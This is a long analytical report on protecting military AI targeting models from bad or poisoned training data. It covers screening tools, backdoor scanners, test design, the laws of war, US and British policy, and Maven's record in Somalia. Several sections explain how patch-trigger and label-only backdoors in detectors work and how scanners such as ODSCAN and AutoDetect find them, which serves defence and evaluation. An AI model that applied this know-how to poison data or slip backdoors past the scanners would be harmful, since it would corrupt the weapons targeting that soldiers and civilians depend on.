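A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged since signing, not that the scene was genuine. If a drone films a plywood tank and signs the video on board, the signature is still valid. A signature can also be valid when the label is wrong or when an intruder signed the file with a stolen key. Signing inside the camera leaves less time for tampering than signing at headquarters.

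### Dividing the work and holding new data

An army can have two randomly chosen annotators label each image, so that one corrupt annotator can't decide a label alone. If 4 of 125 annotators work for the enemy, both of an image's annotators will be corrupt about 0.08% of the time, or for nearly 3,900 images in a set of 5 million. A third person should therefore approve the labels, and nobody who labels or approves training images should be able to change the test set.

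Most people who work with training data only need to read it. If changing an approved file takes two people, a thief with one stolen login can copy the data but can't alter it. Every change should also go into a log that the system's own administrators can't edit.

New data should wait in separate storage that the training software can't reach. Waiting helps even before anyone examines the data, because in the meantime a crew may learn that the tank it filmed was a decoy, or a supplier may report a break-in. Partners on Ukraine's Avengers Labs never hold the images, so they have to rely on Ukraine to do this.

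### How AutoDetect finds a patch

Software can search the quarantined data for signs of tampering. Liezenga and colleagues, who tested the patch attack on a military detector, also built a screening tool called AutoDetect. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs becomes fairly good at rebuilding roads, trees and vehicles, but does badly on patterns that were rare in those photographs, such as a garish printed patch.

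AutoDetect rebuilds a 320-by-320-pixel image and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the image and records the highest average error found at any position. It flags the image if that figure lies at the extreme upper end of the range of errors from a small set of images known to be clean. The researchers suggest a cut-off at the top 5% or stricter.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a screen separates poisoned images from clean ones. It is the probability that the screen gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, although its autoencoder was trained only on COCO. The best alternative on the military images scored 0.902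 there but 0.633 on COCO, and was too slow to screen either of the larger datasets in full within a week. Methods designed to find defects in factory products did little better than guessing, probably because they are built for clean images that all look alike.

The test suited AutoDetect because the patch was plainly visible, digitally added and exactly the size of the sliding window. With the same window, the score on COCO fell to 0.802 for a patch 20 pixels across, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503, about the same as guessing, for 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches could affect a model enough to matter, but a 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of the nine sizes in their own attack tests on YOLOv10 with 30% of the images altered. However, the false labels may have caused most of the model's errors in those tests.

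AutoDetect also looks only at pixels. It would find nothing wrong with the CIS-BA images, because that attack changes only the labels.

The screen needs some images that are known to be clean. For the military dataset, the researchers used 99, which is few enough to check by hand, but the check has to be thorough. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier research in which a different screen did worse than guessing when one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

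AutoDetect could also wrongly flag the images an army most needs. It most easily found a chessboard patch, whose stark contrast is rare in ordinary scenes. The black and white stripes on Russian trucks have a similar contrast, so AutoDetect might well flag genuine pictures of them as tampered with.

### Why most flagged images are clean

Half the images in TNO's test were poisoned, because each picture appeared once with the patch and once without. That share doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect how likely a flagged image is to be poisoned.

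Suppose that 1,000 of one million images are poisoned, and that a screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 900 poisoned images and 49,950 clean ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged images will be poisoned.

At 30 seconds each, reviewing the flagged images would take about 424 hours, or more than five working days for a team of ten. The army could instead discard every flagged image. That would reduce the number of poisoned images from 1,000 to 100, but it would also remove 5% of the clean data. The clean images lost would tend to be those with unusual camouflage, damage or light, which are the hardest to replace.

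If a second screen had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would flag 810 poisoned images and about 2,500 clean ones among the 50,850 already flagged. Roughly a quarter of the images flagged twice would then be poisoned. Two screens that both look for unusual pixels will often make the same mistakes, so pairing one that examines pixels with one that looks for suspicious labels would probably work better.

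### What spot checks miss

Random inspection works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If someone has altered 250 of five million items, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 60,000.

Even then, the inspector has to recognise an altered image. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. If inspectors recognise only 14% of altered images, they need a sample of about 425,000 images for the same 95% chance of finding one.

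Good provenance records can greatly reduce the number of items an army needs to check. Suppose the five million items arrived in 1,000 batches of 5,000, and all 250 altered items are in the same batch. A random sample of 60 items from that batch would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. Sampling every batch this way would take 60,000 checks, about as many as sampling the whole dataset at random. But if the records show that only ten batches came from a new supplier, and the army has reason to distrust that supplier, it can check 60 items from each of those batches, or 600 in total.

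### Cleaning data from a few known examples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from images that an expert has already verified. In the main tests there were 22: two clean images from each of ten classes, and two that the expert had confirmed as poisoned. So few examples can't train an ordinary classifier, so the researchers first trained a model on a separate set of photographs to place similar images close together. SAGE then gives each unverified image a score:

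poison score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_m g_m) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m), where w_j = e^(τ s_j)

Here m is the number of verified images, s_j is the new image's similarity to verified image j, and g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The preset number τ controls how heavily the score weights the closest matches. SAGE removes any image with a score of 0.5 or more.

In an invented example with τ = 10, an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.67, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, its score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep it.

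The researchers tested SAGE on attacks that leave every label correct, which are the hardest for people to spot. In CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, they poisoned 500 images to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed no more than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defence.

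SAGE's results were weaker in other tests. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, it found an average of 126 of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. There were only 20 trials, so this was a fall from six successes to two. SAGE reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 90–94% to 13–46%.

SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned images to start, which is the hardest requirement for an army to meet. If 1% of the data is poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an expert who recognised every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 images to find two. If 250 of five million items are poisoned, the expert would have to inspect about 40,000. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset after an army has found some tampering than to discovering the tampering.

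False alarms would also be a bigger problem if poisoned images were rarer. On CIFAR-10, SAGE removed between 0.5% and 1% of the clean images. At a rate of 0.7%, it would remove about 35,000 clean images from a set of five million to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

The verified images must also be correct and cover every class. When the researchers chose the clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. They did not test what happens when an expert wrongly certifies a poisoned image as clean, or when an attacker deliberately makes the poisoned images differ from one another. They also tested only classifiers of ordinary photographs and warn that performance may decline on other kinds of image, so thermal and radar images would be a concern.

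### Robust training and certified defences

Some defences work during training. EPIC, one of the methods Han and colleagues compared with SAGE, drops examples that would change the model's weights differently from the others. On CIFAR-10, it held attack success to between 0 and 15%. But when the model trained from scratch, EPIC discarded about 40% of the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, it discarded about 40,000 images and left the attack success rate unchanged at 30%.

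This approach would be risky for rare targets. If an army has 40 pictures of a new air defence vehicle among 50,000 others, the effect of those 40 on the model may be as isolated as that of a poisoned group, so the training software could drop them.

Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. A common design divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. An altered image can affect only the model trained on its part. If 70 of 100 models vote "tank" and 30 vote "truck", an attacker who altered 19 images in any way could switch at most 19 votes, so "tank" would still win by at least 51 to 49.

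Dividing the training data among models that vote also makes each model less accurate. To withstand 250 altered images, the army would need at least 501 models, even if all of them agreed. Each would then train on fewer than 10,000 of the five million images. On a learning curve with b = 0.322 and no floor, dividing the data among just 100 models would raise each model's miss rate from 10% to 44%, though voting might recover some of the loss.

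The guarantee also depends on conditions that armies often can't meet. The models must not share anything the attacker could have tampered with. If all 100 start from the same downloaded pretrained model, a backdoor in it could affect every vote. The defender also has to assume a maximum number of altered images, and a single staged convoy could supply thousands of frames. Object detectors are harder to protect this way, because the models have to agree on which boxes refer to the same vehicle before they can vote on its class. The guarantee covers only whether the attacker can change the answer, so it can hold even when the models would have mistaken a tank for a truck without any tampering.

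### Inspecting the finished model

An army that buys a model often can't see its training data, but it can still examine the model for backdoors. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that distinguishes possible soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but has a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

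IARPA ran TrojAI to develop ways of finding such backdoors. The organisers repeatedly gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and scored how well the teams' software told them apart. One approach that emerged, weight analysis, searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when inspectors have similar models for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the pattern that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach.

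The best example for object detectors is a scanner called ODSCAN. It first chooses likely pairs of classes, such as "tank" and "truck". It then puts a patch near the tanks in a few clean images and adjusts the patch step by step to make the detector classify them as trucks. It concentrates on the boxes that respond most. If it finds a patch that causes this error reliably and with high confidence, it reports a backdoor.

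In tests on 594 detectors, of which 290 had a backdoor, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time on average. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older methods averaged 50 hours.

Those detectors were almost evenly divided between clean and backdoored, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose an army scans 200 models, two of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 94% of backdoors and wrongly flags 6% of clean models. It will probably flag both backdoored models, along with about 12 clean ones. Fourteen models are few enough to investigate individually, so they are easier to manage than 50,850 flagged images.

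Some clean models are hard to tell from backdoored ones. Patches can fool many ordinary detectors more than half the time, even when nobody has tampered with the training data. TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are misleading shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as relying on mud to recognise tanks. When a scanner flags a model for such a shortcut, nobody has sabotaged the model, but the warning is still useful because an enemy could exploit the same weakness.

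Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so a search for patches would be a poor way to find CIS-BA's trigger, which is an arrangement of two ordinary objects. The scanners were also very sensitive to details of how the organisers had trained the models, such as the learning rate. Good results on one supplier's models are therefore weak evidence that a scanner will work on another's. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the advantage was less reliable on models held back from the competition.

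A backdoor that works only some of the time may be harder to find, and an enemy facing hundreds of drones might be content with one that worked half the time. In one set of TrojAI tests on language models, most scanners did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. In another, scanners that had scored perfectly varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

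Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that the same is true of research on attacks. Its SABER programme is meant to test AI on military equipment in the field. Four months of planning are followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles, according to the armed forces communications association AFCEA. The programme is still under way and has no published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May covering ground and air systems.

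### Repairing a model or going back

If inspectors find a backdoor, engineers can try to remove it. In a test on image classifiers, one simple TrojAI method, pruning weights, left the attack working 24% of the time. It also reduced the accuracy of models without a backdoor to 51%, so an army that used it after a false alarm could ruin a good model. A more elaborate method, which corrects the model's internal signals while it runs, reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy above 95%. However, it relied on 300 clean reference images and on training with 288 other models, half of them backdoored, and an army may not have these resources.

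Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that it is gone. Going back to a version from before the tampering is safer, if the army knows when the tampering happened. Suppose it retrains a model every month and discovers in July that a bad batch arrived in March. The February model doesn't contain that batch, but it also lacks five months of data on changes in the enemy's camouflage. If the army kept the data, the provenance records and the training settings, it can retrain the July model without the bad batch and lose much less. The stored copies need to be kept where people with access to the working files can't alter them.

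### Checking new data during a war

While new images are in quarantine, the model in the field gets further out of date. In the earlier example, where crews put nets over a tenth of the remaining uncovered vehicles each month, recall falls from 90% to about 87% in two weeks and 85% in a month. If there are 1,000 enemy vehicles on the front, a two-week delay means missing about 26 more of them.

Skipping the checks to save time could do more harm than the delay. Defense Daily's *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity Is Top Priority*, an opinion article, argues that retraining on unvalidated data could leave a model inaccurate for weeks or months. An enemy can also exploit the hurry by parking decoys in a new paint pattern where the drones will film them.

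Human review causes most of the delay. For example, ten people would need five days to review 50,850 flagged images. Automated checks are much faster. SAGE screened 50,000 small images in four minutes on one server, and at that speed five million would take less than seven hours. Verifying signatures is also quick, and ODSCAN takes minutes.

Engineers can save time by reviewing the riskiest data most carefully. Footage that the army's own drones digitally signed on board might need only automated checks and a review of a small sample, while footage from a broker or a social media channel gets a full review before use. Engineers can also limit how much of a training update comes from any one road, unit or supplier, so that a single staged convoy can't dominate it.

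A quickly retrained model can first run beside the old one on an analyst's screen, so that people can examine the cases where the two disagree. Weapons can keep using the old version until the new one passes its final tests. This comparison would reveal many labelling mistakes, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor's trigger appeared.

Hershkovitz advises officials responsible for such systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and plan to work under uncertainty. An army should therefore decide in advance who can order a return to an older model and how operators will manage with its lower recall. It should also base the length of the quarantine on how fast the enemy changes. A five-day review is probably worthwhile for pictures of the striped trucks, but by the end of a two-month review the crews may have repainted them.

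## Testing the model and deciding whether to use it

No matter how carefully an army has checked its data, it still has to test the finished model on images that were not used to build it.

### Keeping the test images separate

Engineers often split a dataset into training and test sets by picking images at random, but with video this hardly separates the two sets. If a random 80% of the frames in each clip go into the training set and the other 20% into the test set, 96% of the test frames will have at least one neighbouring frame in the training set (1 − 0.2²).

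Suppose engineers remove most of these near-duplicates, but 40% of the test frames still have a close match in the training set. If the model finds 98% of the vehicles in those frames and 60% in the rest, the tester will report a recall of 75%, but the army should expect 60% in a village that isn't in the training data. Testers can detect this inflation by measuring how similar each test frame is to its closest training frame, then scoring the model separately on the similar and dissimilar frames.

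A better method is to hold back whole groups of images before training begins.

| Images held back | What a good score suggests | What can still spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight over certain districts | The model works in a new place | A convoy filmed in two districts on the same day |
| The most recent month | The model copes with the enemy's latest changes | Old clips that somebody posted again with a new date |
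| Everything from one type of camera | The model works with a new sensor | Files with no record of the camera |
| Everything from one supplier | The model has not merely learned one supplier's habits | A flight that two suppliers both sold |

Combining these tests uses up a lot of data. If an army holds back a fifth of the places, a fifth of the months and a fifth of the suppliers, and the three are unrelated, only 0.8% of the images will be new in all three ways. For those images to be new to the model, the engineers can train only on images from none of the held-back groups, which leaves 51% of the collection. It may be cheaper to have a separate team film a few hundred new scenes for the final test.

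A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true recall of 70%, and the army tests them all on the same 500 vehicles. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 2 points, so if the versions make independent errors, the best score will probably be about 74%. The army should therefore keep the test images from the supplier, limit the number of attempts, and save some unused images for the final decision.

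### How many trials without a failure

Some failures, such as classifying an ambulance as a military lorry, need to be so rare that a good model may show none in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3.

Under the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. If there are a few failures, the same reasoning gives a higher upper limit on the failure rate.

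| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Each trial also has to be a separate encounter with an ambulance, not another frame from the same encounter. Suppose the 300 trials are really 30 frames from each of ten clips, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same clip. The effective sample size is then about 19, so a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below roughly 15%.

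Suppliers may also find the test hard to pass, even with a model that meets the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. To pass the test about three times in four, a model would need a true failure rate of 0.1%.

Running 300 trials in each of the coverage table's 360 conditions would take 108,000 independent encounters. An army that staged 50 a day would need almost six years. Pooling the conditions makes the test practical but can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model misclassifies every ambulance in 3 of the 360 conditions and none in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.8%, and it has about an 8% chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen trials without a failure. The claim that it fails less than 1% of the time would be true overall, even though it fails every time in those three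 conditions. An army that can run only a few thousand trials should concentrate them on the conditions it most expects to meet and forbid use in the ones it has not tested.

Passing cannot rule out a backdoor, because even 108,000 trials will not set it off if none of them contains the trigger.

Evasion causes a similar problem, because the enemy chooses what to show the model. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. An army should have a team try to fool its model in this way and report the results separately, because a failure rate measured in ordinary scenes does not apply to tricks invented to beat the model.

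### False detections over a wide area

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be very high for a detector that is nearly useless. Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres contains 50 military vehicles, and testers divide it into a million squares, each 10 metres across. A detector finds 40 of the vehicles and also flags 1,000 empty squares. Its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.995%.

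A thousand false detections over that area is realistic. *The AI that transformed American warfare* gives the same rate for Maven in Ukraine, ten per square kilometre. In this example, only 40 of the 1,040 boxes, or 4%, would contain a military vehicle. For half of the boxes to be right, the detector would have to make 25 times fewer false detections, or 0.4 per square kilometre. The review does not give the confidence threshold or the type of terrain, so operators may normally have seen a different rate.

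The rule of three also works for areas. If testers find no false detections over A square kilometres of suitable ground, the false detection rate is below about 3/A per square kilometre. To show a rate below 0.1 per square kilometre, they would need to test 30 square kilometres with no false detections, preferably spread over many separate places.

In an often-quoted comparison from 2024, Maven identified about 60% of targets correctly and human analysts 84%. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but newer public figures do not update it because they measure other things. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy below 30% in some desert conditions but gives no matching figure for people. It also reports a 2025 speech in which Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that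 Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which measures speed, not accuracy.

A buyer should ask for recall in each condition and for false detections per square kilometre, both measured at the threshold that operators will use. The buyer should also ask for a list of what the false detections turned out to be.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Britain and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, and its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

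Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. Reviewers therefore have to establish the legal status of the people and objects in each of the model's classes, as well as their appearance. An enemy tank is nearly always a military objective, but a lorry may or may not be, and "man with a rifle" could describe a shepherd. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to presume that they are, and a similar presumption protects schools and homes. A high confidence score does not remove the doubt if the training labels did not record the facts that determine whether a person or object is a lawful target.

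The rule on precautions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that it isn't. Reviewers need to know what evidence operators will have besides the model's output, and how long they will have to look at it. A detector that shortens the search can give operators more time to check each target, but only if commanders use the time saved for checking instead of attacking more targets.

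Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a targeting model, the answer depends on the circumstances for which the army has evidence, so the coverage table and test results are legal as well as engineering evidence. A weapon that can reliably pick out tanks in open desert might be impossible to direct at a specific military target in a town full of lorries, which would make using it there indiscriminate.

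In *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Essex, Afina (2024) treats data as a key point at which states can prevent violations before anyone uses a system. Afina discusses "precautions in data" alongside the duty of precautions in attack, and argues that reviews of systems that learn need to be repeated. A model retrained after lawyers approve it may make different mistakes, even if its name stays the same.

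None of these rules sets a minimum number of training images, a maximum share of wrong labels or an acceptable failure rate. Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on what the failures are, how often the army will use the model, and what else the army could feasibly do to prevent them.

### US and British policy

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon unless an exemption applies. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang (2026) says in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still lacks a clear definition. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*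 explained both points before the 2023 revision, and neither has changed since.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* deals with training data mostly indirectly. It requires any use of AI in the weapons it covers to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for auditable data sources. The directive also requires realistic testing, but it doesn't set a minimum score for a model or a number of trials.

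It is hard to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of it in cases of urgent military need, when an army is most likely to have out-of-date data.

The 2023 text of the directive may change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. An assessor should check which version is in force on the day of the decision and name it in the record.

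In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the rewrite. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths, hoping that an ally would then close its bases to US forces. He also asked how the new directive would treat targeting recommendations from decision-support software. Rules written for weapons may not cover such software, which includes Maven Smart System. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the word "autonomous" is itself disputed.

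In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to Liang, it would also require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. Both would be very useful to assessors, who can now rarely trace a bad strike back to a bad label. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check these systems, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

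Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers both data and software throughout a system's life, and makes a named senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for its use of AI. Britain also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American directive, JSP 936 leaves each project to decide how much data is enough and what error rate is acceptable. A team can therefore comply fully with either policy and still field a model that has never been tested in snow, provided that someone with the authority accepts the risk.

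### Whether better detection saves civilians

The best argument that targeting models can protect civilians is that a better detector could prevent some of the deaths that occur when people mistake civilians for fighters or don't notice them at all. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

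Manson describes a case in which US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. That difference could easily decide whether a strike can still be called off.

But this is a single case, which the team picked after the event. It does not show how often Maven missed people in similar videos, or how many false boxes it drew at the same setting. An analyst who sees ten boxes on rocks for every one on a person may be slow to reach the right one. The model also identified him only as a person, and a human still had to work out that he was a shepherd.

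After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Kraus notes that Maven had no part in the strike, so nobody knows what it would have detected. Crootof attributes the deaths to confirmation bias, since the operators read ambiguous behaviour as a sign of guilt, and software that drew a box around a car would not have corrected that.

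Other software looks for civilians directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The lists it always checks include the US military's global no-strike list, which can be out of date. Palantir's engineers suggest adding newer sources, such as phone locations, social media and aid workers' reports. This could catch the kind of error behind the Minab strike, but only if one of the sources recorded the school. A search may find nothing because no civilians are there or because nobody has updated the list.

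A model that makes each strike safer for civilians could still increase total civilian deaths. If it halves the average number of civilians killed per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

### What happened in Somalia

Airwars tried to find out whether Maven had reduced civilian harm in practice. In an analysis published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007. He compared the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts. The last row below is derived from the first two.

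| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, but they killed at least 79. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose by about 6 percentage points, but with so few strikes, that rise could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17.

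The larger difficulty is that other things changed around the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported air strikes increased dramatically afterwards. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Most of Trump's first year had passed before Maven arrived. Officers further down the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors.

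It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven. Kraus writes that special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it, and only later found that it sometimes helped. Some early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, which would explain why the operators disconnected it. Maven may therefore have had no effect for part of the "after" period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Maven influenced.

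The death counts are also uncertain. The two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, puts the total since 2007 at 91 to 167. That total includes only incidents for which Airwars considered the reporting fair or the US military had confirmed the deaths, and the military had confirmed only five deaths. The newer analysis therefore either includes weaker reports or uses records that Airwars has since revised.

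The analysis therefore does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced them, which is a fair answer to people who present that benefit as established. But this comparison could easily miss a real benefit, since looser rules might have hidden it. A better test would compare the months between March and December 2017, when the new rules applied but Maven had not arrived, with the months just after, though even that would involve only a few dozen strikes.

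The most useful evidence would be a log of which strikes a model contributed to, but the US military does not appear to keep one. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said Maven helped to identify the 85 targets struck that night in Iraq and Syria. Asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first told Airwars there was no sign of AI in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

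Evidence from Somalia is also becoming scarcer. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Anyone repeating the Airwars comparison for 2026 will have to rely even more on local reports.

### What human reviewers can catch

Armies often answer concerns about bad data by saying that a person checks every target. How much this helps depends partly on how many false detections reach the person, so human review works much better when the detector is already precise. Suppose reviewers check the 1,040 boxes from the earlier example, rejecting 95% of the false ones and accepting 95% of the real ones. They will approve 38 military vehicles and 50 false detections, so more than half of the approved targets will be wrong. If they reject 99% of the false ones instead,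 about a fifth will be wrong.

Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on what caused it. With a clear picture, a reviewer needs only a couple of seconds to reject a boulder that the model has mistaken for a target. A reviewer who learned from the same vague guide as the annotators will probably accept a canvas-covered farm lorry. Extra time won't help a reviewer spot an outdated target record unless they have a recent picture of the site.

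Even good independent evidence can fail to change people's minds. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and that the crew fired despite contradictory data. Crootof calls this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion.

Faster targeting leaves people less time to check each decision. Whitworth has said that a 20-person team using Maven outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each from two people. That might be enough time to check whether a box contains a lorry, but not to request a new satellite image of a school.

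Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed AI could offer is in tension with the need to assess properly who is living near a target. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He did not think tools for checking for civilians would apply to targets such as an invasion fleet.

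However, lack of staff is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Reviewing each of 10,000 targets for five minutes would take 833 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 104 people, a small fraction of the 2,000 people that the 2003 cell needed. A delay of a few hours seldom matters for a barracks that has stood in the same place for years. Delay matters more for moving vehicles, which may be gone in five minutes, so an army should be most reluctant to use a model with untested data against them.

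An army can test its reviewers during an exercise by mixing known errors into their ordinary queue, without telling them which ones they are, and counting how many they reject when working at different speeds. The errors should include farm lorries and outdated records as well as boulders. They should also be about as rare as they would be in the field, since people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. The exercise has to be cut off from live weapons so that a missed error can't lead to a strike.

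### A sample decision record

Whoever approves a model should write down what evidence supports the decision and what would reverse it. Hudson, in an opinion article on Maven's use in Iran, borrows the error budget from software engineering. Engineers agree in advance on how much failure they will accept, and if a service exceeds that level, they stop releasing new versions until they understand why. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. At that scale, an error that affected 1% of strikes would affect 135.

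Setting the limits in advance matters because commanders who have come to rely on a model will find reasons to keep it. The limits also have to allow for chance. Suppose a detector found 82% of vehicles in its acceptance test, and the army will suspend it if it finds fewer than 70 of any 100 consecutive vehicles that staff have confirmed by other means. If its recall is still 82%, the chance that the army will wrongly suspend it after a check of 100 vehicles is less than 1%. If recall has fallen to 67%, as in the earlier example of vehicles under nets, the chance of suspension after each check is about 70%.

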